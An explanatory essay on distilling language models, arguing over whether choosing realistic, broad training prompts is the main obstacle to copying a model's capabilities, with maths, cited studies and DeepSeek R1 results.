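# Why a language model's capabilities are hard to copy by training on its outputs, and what the choice of prompts has to do with it

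## How one language model is trained to copy another

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the usual aim is to give a weaker student some of a stronger teacher's abilities. A developer may distil its own large model into a smaller and cheaper one, or distil a competitor's model through the paid interface that any customer uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* calls distillation authorized when it happens inside one company or under a permissive license, and adversarial when the copier works covertly, often against the provider's terms. People disagree about how much of a leading model's ability can be copied this way. Part of the dispute concerns the choice of prompts, because the student trains only on the teacher's answers to the prompts the copier chose.

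A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's question, but also instructions from the surrounding software, attached files, the results of tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

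$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Copying the model means making the student's distribution close to the teacher's on the prompts that matter.

### The procedure

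The copier collects prompts, sends each one to the teacher, records one or more answers, and trains the student to give those answers high probability. This training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which a developer would also use if human experts had written the answers. Most copiers filter the answers before training. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions and kept the correct and readable ones. It then fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them and used no other kind of training, as TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) recounts.

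Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training methods, gives the sizes of three public collections of prompts and answers. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. That is roughly 200 tokens per prompt in Stanford Alpaca and more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, which consists of long reasoning. The number of prompts grew little between 2024 and 2025, so most of the increase in tokens came from longer answers.

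### The objective, and who chooses the prompts

Training adjusts the student's parameters to make this average as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D$ is the prompt distribution, meaning the kinds of prompts in the collection and how often each occurs. The term in brackets is zero when the student assigns the teacher's answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lambert shows that the average is the sum of the entropy of the teacher's answers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. The entropy measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the student can't change it. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The loss therefore reaches its minimum, which is the entropy, when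 the student matches the teacher on every prompt that has nonzero probability under $D$.

Take two prompts with two possible answers each, and invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Teacher | Student before training | Loss | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | "408" 0.9, "398" 0.1 | "408" 0.6, "398" 0.4 | 0.551 | 0.325 |
| Why does this test fail? | "parser bug" 0.8, "bad test" 0.2 | "parser bug" 0.3, "bad test" 0.7 | 1.035 | 0.500 |

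The first loss is $-(0.9 \ln 0.6 + 0.1 \ln 0.4) = 0.551$, and the second is calculated in the same way. If $D$ gives each prompt half the weight, the overall loss is 0.793 and its floor is 0.413, so improving either answer lowers the loss. If the copier never thought of the debugging question, $D$ puts all its weight on the arithmetic. The loss then starts at 0.551, and training can bring it down to its floor of 0.325 while the student still gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.3. In a real network both prompts run through the same parameters, so training on one also changes the answers to the other, sometimes for the better, but the objective doesn't ensure that they improve.

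The copier supplies the prompt $x$, and the teacher responds with $y$. The teacher's responses don't identify the other prompts it could have handled. The copier can also ask the teacher to write prompts, and developers often have models expand a few seed examples into many, but someone still has to decide what to ask for.

The width of $D$ is how many of the kinds of task that matter in use appear among the training prompts. Its realism is how closely those prompts resemble what users and their software send. A million competition algebra problems have very little width. One-line questions on law, medicine and programming have more width but poor realism, at least for a student that will work as a coding agent, because such an agent typically works with a whole code repository, a half-finished change and pages of error messages.

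### Early history

The method began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run a model. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained compact networks on labels produced by a large ensemble of models. Where suitable unlabeled data were scarce, they generated artificial inputs, according to AI Engineer's *Distillation*. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits the term "distillation" to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* the same year.

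Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible label, which they called soft targets. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. A teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and for another 2 the reverse. These ratios contain information about which digits look alike. Because such small probabilities barely affect the loss, the method first flattens both models' distributions by raising a setting called the temperature. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets.

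The experimenters then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and only 14 after the experimenters raised its built-in bias towards answering "3". So a student can learn to handle inputs that its training set lacks entirely, which is evidence against the view that the prompts decide everything. But seeing the teacher's probability for "3" on every image of another digit helped the student, and the experimenters chose the bias correction that gave the best result on the test itself. The student did worse when the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, getting 47.3% of the test wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

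Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to whole sentences in machine translation. Matching the teacher's distribution over every possible translation would require summing over exponentially many sentences, so they trained the student on a single high-scoring translation from the teacher for each source sentence. With the simplest search, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, yet their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They also mention training on random samples from the teacher, which gives exactly the objective above.

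Both experiments reused inputs from an existing training set (60,000 images of digits in one, four million sentences in the other), so the experimenters already had the right prompts. Someone copying a commercial model from outside has no such set.

### What a copier can see

The objective needs nothing from the teacher beyond text. Providers differ in how much more than the final answer they return, and the possibilities run roughly from least to most:

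1. **Final answers.** Every provider of a commercial model returns these.
2. **Answers with reasoning summaries.** Leading models work through a problem in a chain of thought before they answer, and most commercial providers show only a shortened account of it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models even the summary is missing unless the customer asks for it, and a different model writes it, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise offers a summary on request and withholds the raw text. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 series.
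3. **The full chain of thought.** DeepSeek returns it beside the answer for its V4 models, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents. One recorded instance is a reasoning trace. No display setting in Anthropic's own interface returns it, although AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want it for the older Claude 4 models to contact their account team.
4. **Token probabilities.** These are the numbers the teacher assigned to the tokens it wrote and to the likeliest alternatives. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out requests for them whenever reasoning is switched on, and customers cannot switch it off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can on cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna.
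5. **The weights.** With the model's parameters on their own machines, copiers can read out full traces, probabilities and internal activations for any prompt they like. The developers of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 offer this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer it for their leading models.

Access to a model, even to its weights, does not include the prompts the developer trained it on, so a copier at the fifth level still has to choose $D$.

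### Where distillation falls in the training of a model

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then applies supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the reward might depend on whether the code passes its tests. A task together with its files, tools and automatic grader is called an environment. RL needs tasks just as distillation needs prompts, but it does not need a teacher's answers because the model learns from its own attempts.

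In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert places distillation from another developer's model mainly in the fine-tuning stage and in "midtraining", a late phase of training on large amounts of selected text. He describes it as a way to seed reasoning behaviour. The developer training the new model still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive RL afterwards.

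Companies routinely distill their own models. Google trained Gemma 3 with help from a larger teacher, which is the original use of distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer pattern at DeepSeek and several other developers, which train a separate expert for each domain with RL and then merge the experts into one student by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the experts act as teachers and score every token. These teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are versions of the same base model that have been trained further in one domain.

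### What the student takes over

A student may pick up the teacher's style (the tone, layout, length and hedging of its answers), its capability (the ability to get a kind of task right), or both. A student trained on a strong model's contract reviews may soon produce the same headings and cautious phrasing, but it needs capability to notice that clause 14 contradicts clause 3. The training loss weights every token equally, so a token of polite preamble counts as much as the digit that determines whether the answer is right. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an early study cited by AI Engineer, describes students that wrote persuasively but had substantial gaps in their facts.

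Training on a teacher's outputs can improve a student's capabilities in two ways. Elicitation brings out an ability the student already had. For example, a model trained on thousands of algebra textbooks may fail at algebra because it answers immediately, and a modest number of worked solutions can teach it to write the steps first. Extraction gives the student something it lacked. If its pretraining data contained nothing about a certain programming library, the student has to learn the library's functions from the teacher's answers, prompt by prompt.

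A rough way to tell elicitation from extraction is to sample the student many times before any distillation. If it is occasionally correct, and more often than guessing would produce, it probably already had the ability. Elicitation should need far fewer prompts, since they only have to establish a habit, whereas extraction needs prompts that draw out each missing piece. The two are seldom easy to separate in practice. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions had already been trained on a good deal of mathematics, so a higher score on a mathematics test could reflect either.

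## The case that choosing the prompts is the hard part

A copier trains the student on prompts from $D$, but users will judge it on their own prompts. Let $U$ be the distribution of prompts that users and their software will send. The training objective depends on $D$ and the teacher's answers, but not on $U$. People who regard prompts as the scarce ingredient base their case on this omission.

### From training prompts to the prompts of use

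Let $e(x)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student at prompt $x$. Training lowers the average of $e$ over $D$, while users experience the average over $U$. Multiplying and dividing by $D(x)$ connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim U}[e(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{U(x)}{D(x)}\,e(x) \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{U(x)}{D(x)}$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which $D$ under-represents anything that users send. If the training prompts mirror use exactly, $C$ is 1.

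Suppose half of users' prompts are about debugging and half are about mathematics, but only 1% of the training prompts are about debugging. Then $C$ is 0.5/0.01, or 50. If training has reduced the average divergence over $D$ to 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the average over $U$ is at most 0.5. A student can reach that limit if it matches the teacher perfectly on mathematics but has a divergence of 1 on debugging, since its average is then 0.01 over $D$ and 0.5 over $U$. A developer who looks only at the training loss will think this student is an excellent copy.

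If users send prompts that $D$ does not include, the ratio's denominator is zero for those prompts and no finite $C$ exists. The bound is then uninformative, and the student's behaviour on those prompts depends entirely on how it generalises.

Statisticians call this problem covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use but the relation between input and output stays the same. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) pairs this assumption with a second one, overlap, which requires that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training, and describes the two together as strong. Distillation satisfies the first with almost no effort, since the teacher normally answers a given prompt the same way regardless of who sends it or why, but a copier can fail to satisfy overlap. *An introduction to domain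 adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that no method can guarantee performance above chance if there is no limit on how far training and use may differ.

Where overlap holds but is thin, the copier needs more examples. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) bound the error for a family of methods that fit smooth functions to noisy data. The part of the bound due to noise grows in proportion to the largest ratio (their $B$, the $C$ used here) and shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the training set has to grow about as fast as $C$ to hold that part steady. Their theorem doesn't cover large neural networks, but simple counting gives the same scaling in the debugging case, since a collection with 1% debugging prompts must be fifty times as large as one with 50% to contain the same number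 of them.

$C$ is pessimistic because one very rare prompt can make it enormous while hardly affecting the average user. Ma and colleagues therefore also analyze a weaker condition, which limits only the ratio's average over the prompts seen in use.

The algebra has a more serious weakness if $x$ means an exact string of text. Hardly any long prompt from a real user appears word for word in a training collection, so $C$ would be infinite for every student, even the good ones. The bound is useful only when $x$ stands for a kind of task and $e(x)$ for the average divergence on tasks of that kind. This assumes that training on some tasks of a kind teaches the student to do the others. How broad a kind can be before that assumption fails is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement about prompts is about this question.

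### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that $U$ consists of 10,000 equally common kinds of task, and that the student learns each kind only from examples of that kind. Suppose also that the copier can draw prompts at random from $U$, which a real copier usually can't do.

The probability that a given kind is missing from 10,000 random prompts is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.37. With 100,000 prompts, hardly any kind is missing and the average kind has ten examples. But the count varies from kind to kind, and if the student needs ten examples to learn a kind, 46% of kinds still have too few.

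| Prompts | How the copier chose them | Kinds with no example | Kinds with fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at random from $U$ | 37% | nearly all |
| 100,000 | at random from $U$ | almost none | 46% |
| 188,000 | at random from $U$ | almost none | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | from 2,000 kinds only | 80% | 80% |

Someone who can sample from $U$ needs fewer than 200,000 prompts to cover 99% of the kinds. The copier in the last row has five times as many, with 500 for each of its 2,000 kinds, and still misses 80% of the work. If it bought answers to ten million prompts from those same kinds, it would still miss that 80%. The difficulty in this example is knowing what the other 8,000 kinds are.

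The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing carries over between kinds. Suppose instead that the 10,000 kinds form 100 families of 100, and that ten examples from anywhere in a family teach the student the whole family. Then 10,000 random prompts give each family about a hundred examples, and the student learns everything. The copier with 2,000 kinds might also teach the student everything if those kinds are spread across all the families, but if they make up 20 complete families, the student still misses 80%. So transfer can make up for a narrow collection of prompts, but only when the collection includes kinds from most of the families. A copier who picks convenient tasks, such as those with answers that are easy to check, is likely to pick kinds from the same families.

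Real tasks aren't equally common either. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) sorted a large collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software by type of task, and the four most common types made up over 48% of the collection. Question answering occurred 14,176 times, state tracking 16 times and game strategy 10 times. This helps a copier who wants a student that is adequate for most everyday requests, since a few common types account for much of the traffic. But a random draw yields very few examples of the rare types, which is a problem for a copier who wants the teacher's full range. An average over $U$ may also understate what the rare types are worth, because a customer who needs a model for one unusual job cares only about that job.

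### Why realistic prompts are hard to invent

Someone copying a model without access to real prompts can make some up, most cheaply by having a language model write them. But models write requests quite unlike the ones people send.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model can pass for a human user in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They extracted 2,000 aims from real conversations with chatbots, gave each aim to a model, and had the model play the user in a new conversation with an assistant. A conversation passed as natural if at least one of three detectors gave at least a 50% chance that a person had written the user's messages. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the user, 10.2% of conversations passed.

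Part of the difference was that real users revealed what they wanted more gradually and in fewer words. Their first messages contained 56% of what they would eventually ask for, compared with 70–77% for models told to act as users. Real users also used a median of 34 words per requirement, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 83. Other comparisons found similar differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), short messages made up 29% of human turns and 1% of turns from GPT-4o, an older model.

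Some of this may not matter for distillation. A detector can pick up a habit of phrasing that has no effect on what the student learns, and adding typing errors to a collection of prompts is unlikely to improve it much. The information that users leave out matters more. If a user asks for a report and mentions only in the third message that it is for a regulator, the teacher has to ask, guess or revise, and its answers show the student how. The teacher has no reason to do any of this when the first message contains everything it needs.

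Simulated users also make different requests from real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that real users mostly asked the chatbot to find information or produce content, while simulated users frequently asked for analysis or guidance on method and were more easily satisfied. The difference in requests is a worse problem for a copier than wordiness, because it changes the mix of tasks in $D$.

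Gul and colleagues built a better imitator of users, UserLM-2.0, by training a small model with RL against a detector that they kept retraining as the model improved. It passed as natural in 71.8% of conversations. By a stricter measure, which also required the simulated user to convey at least 80% of the aim and end the conversation properly, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, against 80.2% for real conversations. When it had seven requirements to convey, that success rate fell to 12.6%. The model is cheap to run, at about 11 cents per hundred usable conversations. But its training started from nearly 200,000 real conversations, so a copier needs a good supply of real prompts to generate more.

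Real prompts for ordinary chat are available to anyone in WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million non-toxic conversations. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that a random sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic collections, but the pool was large enough to select 5,000 users who were substantially more diverse than any of the synthetic sets. The argument that prompts are scarce is therefore weakest for everyday chatbot questions, and it becomes stronger as the work gets longer. The median WildChat conversation has two turns, compared with eight in the collection that *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes, where people's intentions often changed during the conversation. When Gul and colleagues dropped conversations with a single user message and applied their other filters, only about 6% of WildChat was left.

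Model-written prompts also cluster. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared mathematics problems written by people with problems written by six models. Tasks that require the pupil to compute something made up about 49% of the human problems and 81% of the models'. Tasks that require analysis and tasks that require connecting ideas each made up less than 1% of the models' problems. If the human problems stand for $U$ and the models' problems for $D$, tasks other than computing make up 51% of $U$ and 19% of $D$, so $C$ is at least about 2.7. For the rarest forms it must be much higher.

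Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, saw the same thing in conversations. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 100,000 of them and compared a sample with real exchanges from 4chan's politics board. The synthetic conversations formed a separate region with several dense clumps, and the overlap in wording between pairs was about three times as high as in the real ones. The separation is unsurprising, since no one would expect a chatbot to write like the board's users, but the choice of forum doesn't explain the clumps or the repetition. When the researchers had the model rewrite real posts to remove abuse, the results were as varied as the originals. A model can preserve variety in existing text much more easily than it can create it from scratch.

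Even a realistic prompt may be useless for distillation. If teacher and student already answer it alike, $e(x)$ is close to zero and there is little to learn. *DeltaPrompts* (2026) sampled both models 16 times on each prompt in a standard collection of questions about charts and documents. The two models gave the same distribution of answers on up to 69% of the prompts. Removing those prompts didn't solve the problem, because the remaining prompts were much less diverse. A copier wants prompts that are realistic, varied and beyond the student's present ability, and each requirement leaves fewer prompts that meet the others.

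### When the prompt includes a place to work

An agent's prompt includes its files and the result of every command it runs. The teacher may try different commands each time, so the copier has to provide a working environment that responds correctly to any of them.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkBorne*, built 7,882 such tasks for agents that operate a computer through text commands. The average task came with 350 files in nested folders. They compared three ways of making tasks. In the first, a model wrote an instruction and then fabricated files to go with it, an average of 11 per workspace. In the second, a model received real files from the web and wrote a task that used them. These workspaces averaged 283 files, but the tasks were barely longer, taking the teacher an average of 28 turns instead of 26.

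In the third method, which was the researchers' own, a model chose some real files as the starting point and others as an example of the finished work, then inferred what task would lead from one to the other. In one case it paired a library for scheduling reviews with a flashcard application, and the task was to build the scheduler into the application. Tasks made this way took the teacher 45 turns.

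Almost 99% of the files in the full collection came straight from the web. The method gets its realism from these files, so it is limited to what people have published. That rarely includes material such as a company's half-finished database migration together with the email thread explaining why it stopped.

Developers of coding models also draw tasks from real work. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) names a reliable supply of checkable tasks with working environments as one of two core challenges in scaling up agent training. Its team turned proposed code changes on GitHub into tasks, and had to remove many with ambiguous instructions, inconsistent environments or tests that checked the wrong thing. Fully synthetic environments, by contrast, are too clean, because real tools fail and return incomplete results. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes this mismatch between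 idealised training environments and the ones that agents meet in use.

Other builders of training tasks agree that tasks are scarce. *Terminal-World* (2026) and *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) both describe a lack of good training data as the fundamental limit on agents of this type. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) names two core bottlenecks, a shortage of diverse, challenging tasks and a shortage of stable environments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each paper introduces a method for generating tasks, and such papers naturally open by describing a shortage.

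The shortage of agent prompts appears to be easing. *Terminal-World* reports 5,723 environments built without human labour and an average cost of $0.17 per teacher run, so one run in each would cost less than $1,000. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on 15,485 runs by Kimi K3. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 43.1% to 61.8%, matching a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model ten times the size. If a team can generate tasks this useful automatically, designing good agent prompts is expensive but feasible. However, the test tasks are also self-contained jobs with automatic checks, so the gain doesn't show how well the student would do inside a real company's systems.

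### Unlimited access to the teacher

Even with unlimited free queries and access to all of the teacher's reasoning, someone copying a model would still have to decide what to ask. Seeing the reasoning would let them learn more from each prompt than they could from final answers alone.

The copier can't try every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of a thousand tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The copier therefore needs some process for producing sensible prompts, and that process defines $D$. Unlimited queries can make up for kinds of task that the process produces too rarely, but not for kinds that it never produces. If a kind's share of $D$ is a thousandth of its share of $U$, the copier can send a thousand times as many queries to get as many examples of it as it would by sampling from $U$.

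*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem that separates answers from inputs in the same way. It concerns a learner who has plenty of labelled examples from one distribution but must perform well on another. Two different target distributions can fit everything the learner has seen, and only a sample of inputs from the target shows which is the real one. The survey concludes that "no amount of labeled source data can compensate" for lacking such a sample. In distillation, the labels are the teacher's answers, and the missing sample is a set of prompts from $U$. However, the theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing else, while a copier already knows that users will want help with spreadsheets, job applications and Python. A copier's guesses therefore go wrong mainly in specialist work and in the details of how users make their requests.

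The copier could ask the teacher what its users want and would get a plausible list, but any prompts the teacher wrote from that list would be tidy and clustered, as model-written prompts usually are.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a developer who can freely choose the inputs when copying its own model into a weaker one, in the hope of leaving unwanted tendencies behind. The post treats this freedom as an advantage, since the developer can avoid situations in which the teacher behaves badly. It also says that keeping the teacher's capabilities may take a huge number of examples that demonstrate them, and that developers may find it hard to predict what knowledge the student will need. Yet it calls distillation cheap, especially for abilities the teacher gained through RL.

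These statements are consistent because they differ in who has the prompts. A developer that trained a model with RL has the tasks it used and can run the finished model on them again. An outside copier with the same access to the model must first find or build equivalent tasks. The cost that Redwood Research calls low is the cost of copying for someone who already has $D$.

A provider also receives a continuous sample of $U$, because every customer request is a draw from it. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, notes that leading developers treat their human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI judgments do about as well. He suggests that part of the advantage may come from the prompts.

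### Where practitioners place the difficulty

Lambert, who helped train the open model Olmo 3, wrote in August 2026 that collections for supervised fine-tuning have been on the order of a million prompts with high-quality answers, and that "getting the prompts is often the hardest part". He added that this is especially true of prompts with carefully designed environments, which the developer can reuse for RL.

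The remark is credible because Lambert assembles such collections himself, but it is narrower than the full argument. He was describing how to build a fine-tuning set, which he regards as only the start of copying a model, and he doesn't compare the cost of prompts with other costs. In the same post he says that the data would be very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that no one expected. A perfect set of prompts would not remove either difficulty.

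His February Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, emphasizes a different difficulty. It calls the use of a teacher's outputs "fundamentally a research problem" because answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Like his August post, it adds that large-scale RL has to follow. The two positions are compatible if choosing the prompts is the hardest part of one stage and other stages are hard for other reasons.

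A commentator at Interconnect, a different newsletter with a similar name, says laboratories distil from competitors mainly to make up quickly for a lack of data, either in general or for uses such as coding. This counts slightly against the view that choosing the prompts is the hard part, because a competitor's model supplies answers. A laboratory short of prompts would have had little to send it, so one that gained a lot from distillation presumably already had prompts and lacked good answers.

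Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is further from this view. It argues that distillation needs little data, and estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to train the student models of DeepSeek's R1. But it also finds that the benefit varied greatly between tests. Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI expects the largest savings for copiers who want one narrow capability. The bound would predict this, since a narrow $U$ is easy to cover. The difference between the tests isn't decisive evidence for the bound, because GPQA also requires more factual knowledge than MATH, and a small student may have no room to store it whatever the prompts are.

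### What would refute the view

The argument fails if students transfer strongly from few prompts. Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s showed some transfer, and recent results in mathematics are more striking. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that training on a fixed number of reasoning traces gave almost the same accuracy whether the traces came from 500 problems or 16,000. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeated training on a single problem nearly matched training on the full collection.

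Neither result shows that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The students were trained and tested on mathematics, which would be one family or a few neighbouring ones in the example above. As with DeepSeek's students, the training may also have brought out an ability they already had.

A decisive experiment would start with a hundred kinds of real work, including long tasks in untidy workspaces, on which the teacher is clearly better than the student. One copy of the student would train on the teacher's answers for ten of the kinds, and another on the same number of answers spread over all hundred. If the first did nearly as well as the second on the other ninety kinds, a copier would not need prompts covering many kinds of work. A second comparison would use the same hundred kinds, but train one student on real prompts and the other on prompts written by a model.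 If the student trained on model-written prompts did nearly as well, a copier would not need real ones.

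## Two opposing cases: copying is cheap, and copying is only a first step

Two groups doubt that choosing the prompts is the main obstacle to copying a model, for opposite reasons. One thinks imitation recovers most of a strong model's ability for a small fraction of the original cost. The other thinks imitation only gets a new model started, and that developers produce most of the ability afterwards with RL.

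### The case that copying is cheap

In a June 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt made the general case that a developer can already reproduce most or all of a model's performance cheaply by training an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. He means a more complete copy than most commercial distillation aims for. The student has about as many parameters as the teacher and is meant to recover basically all of its capabilities. In his central example, a developer takes a base model, which has only been pretrained, improves it with RL, and then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on the improved model's outputs. Greenblatt expects this last step to cost far less than the RL did.

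He doesn't explain why, but the way RL works suggests a reason. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying RL directly to a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt could be tens of thousands of tokens long and earned a single overall reward. A student that imitates the finished model doesn't have to search for good solutions, and it learns from every token of the solutions it copies.

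The same paper lists the computing costs. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, R1 took another 41,000, and creating the data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumes, the data cost about $10,000 of the $294,000 total. These figures support Greenblatt's claim about relative cost, but they leave out the work of collecting the questions, which people who stress prompts consider the expensive part.

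DeepSeek had also run something close to Greenblatt's central example on the way to R1. It fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples and applied RL, which gave an intermediate model called Dev2. It had Dev2 write solutions to a large set of reasoning problems, kept the correct ones, added other material, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This gave Dev3, which had no RL of its own:

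| Test (% correct) | Dev2, after RL | Dev3, trained on Dev2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 28.2 | 24.9 |

In mathematics, science and contest programming, imitation recovered everything Dev2 had gained. Dev3 did slightly better on AIME, perhaps because DeepSeek had discarded Dev2's mistakes, but the difference is only about one problem in thirty. Dev3 did a little worse on obscure facts. About a quarter of Dev3's training examples didn't come from Dev2, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it is still good evidence that a developer can transfer the results of RL back into the same base model, at least for the kinds of problem the developer has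 collected.

If Greenblatt is right that a developer can copy a teacher model using any inputs on which the teacher shows the necessary abilities, then many different sets of prompts could work, and the developer doesn't need to reconstruct the ones used to train the teacher.

He is less sure about pretraining, where a model picks up most of its general knowledge. He expects distillation to take less computation than the original pretraining but doesn't know how much less, or whether, for example, a developer with access to GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computation. The reduction should be larger for someone who wants only some of the abilities. A developer can't get those abilities with little computation by pretraining on the relevant text alone, because unrelated text also contributes to them. The teacher has already learned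 from the unrelated text, so a student can gain that benefit by training on the teacher's answers on the relevant topics.

Redwood Research also warns in its post that distillation will become less efficient if future models do much of their reasoning in internal states that never appear as text. A student trained only on their text will then have more to infer.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-known evidence that copying is cheap comes from six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned and released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained all six on the same collection as Dev3. They had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, while their teacher, R1, had 671 billion and a different base model. *DeepSeek-R1* says that RL could have improved the students substantially, but that the aim was to show what distillation alone could do.

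| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

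A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher in competition mathematics than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models without long reasoning at the time. It scored well below both in science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about ten points of R1 on every test in the table.

DeepSeek also tried RL without a teacher on the same Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, far below the distilled student. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, and that a small model trained by RL alone needs enormous computing power and may still not match a distilled one. But it said that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

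It is less clear how much the students had copied. Of the 804,745 training examples, 49% were mathematics and 26% were code. Those examples were much longer than the rest, so the two subjects supplied about 92% of the tokens. Nearly all the examples consisted of one prompt and one response. The tests in the table are mostly mathematics and programming too, so they measure how well the students did on the kinds of prompt DeepSeek had used in training.

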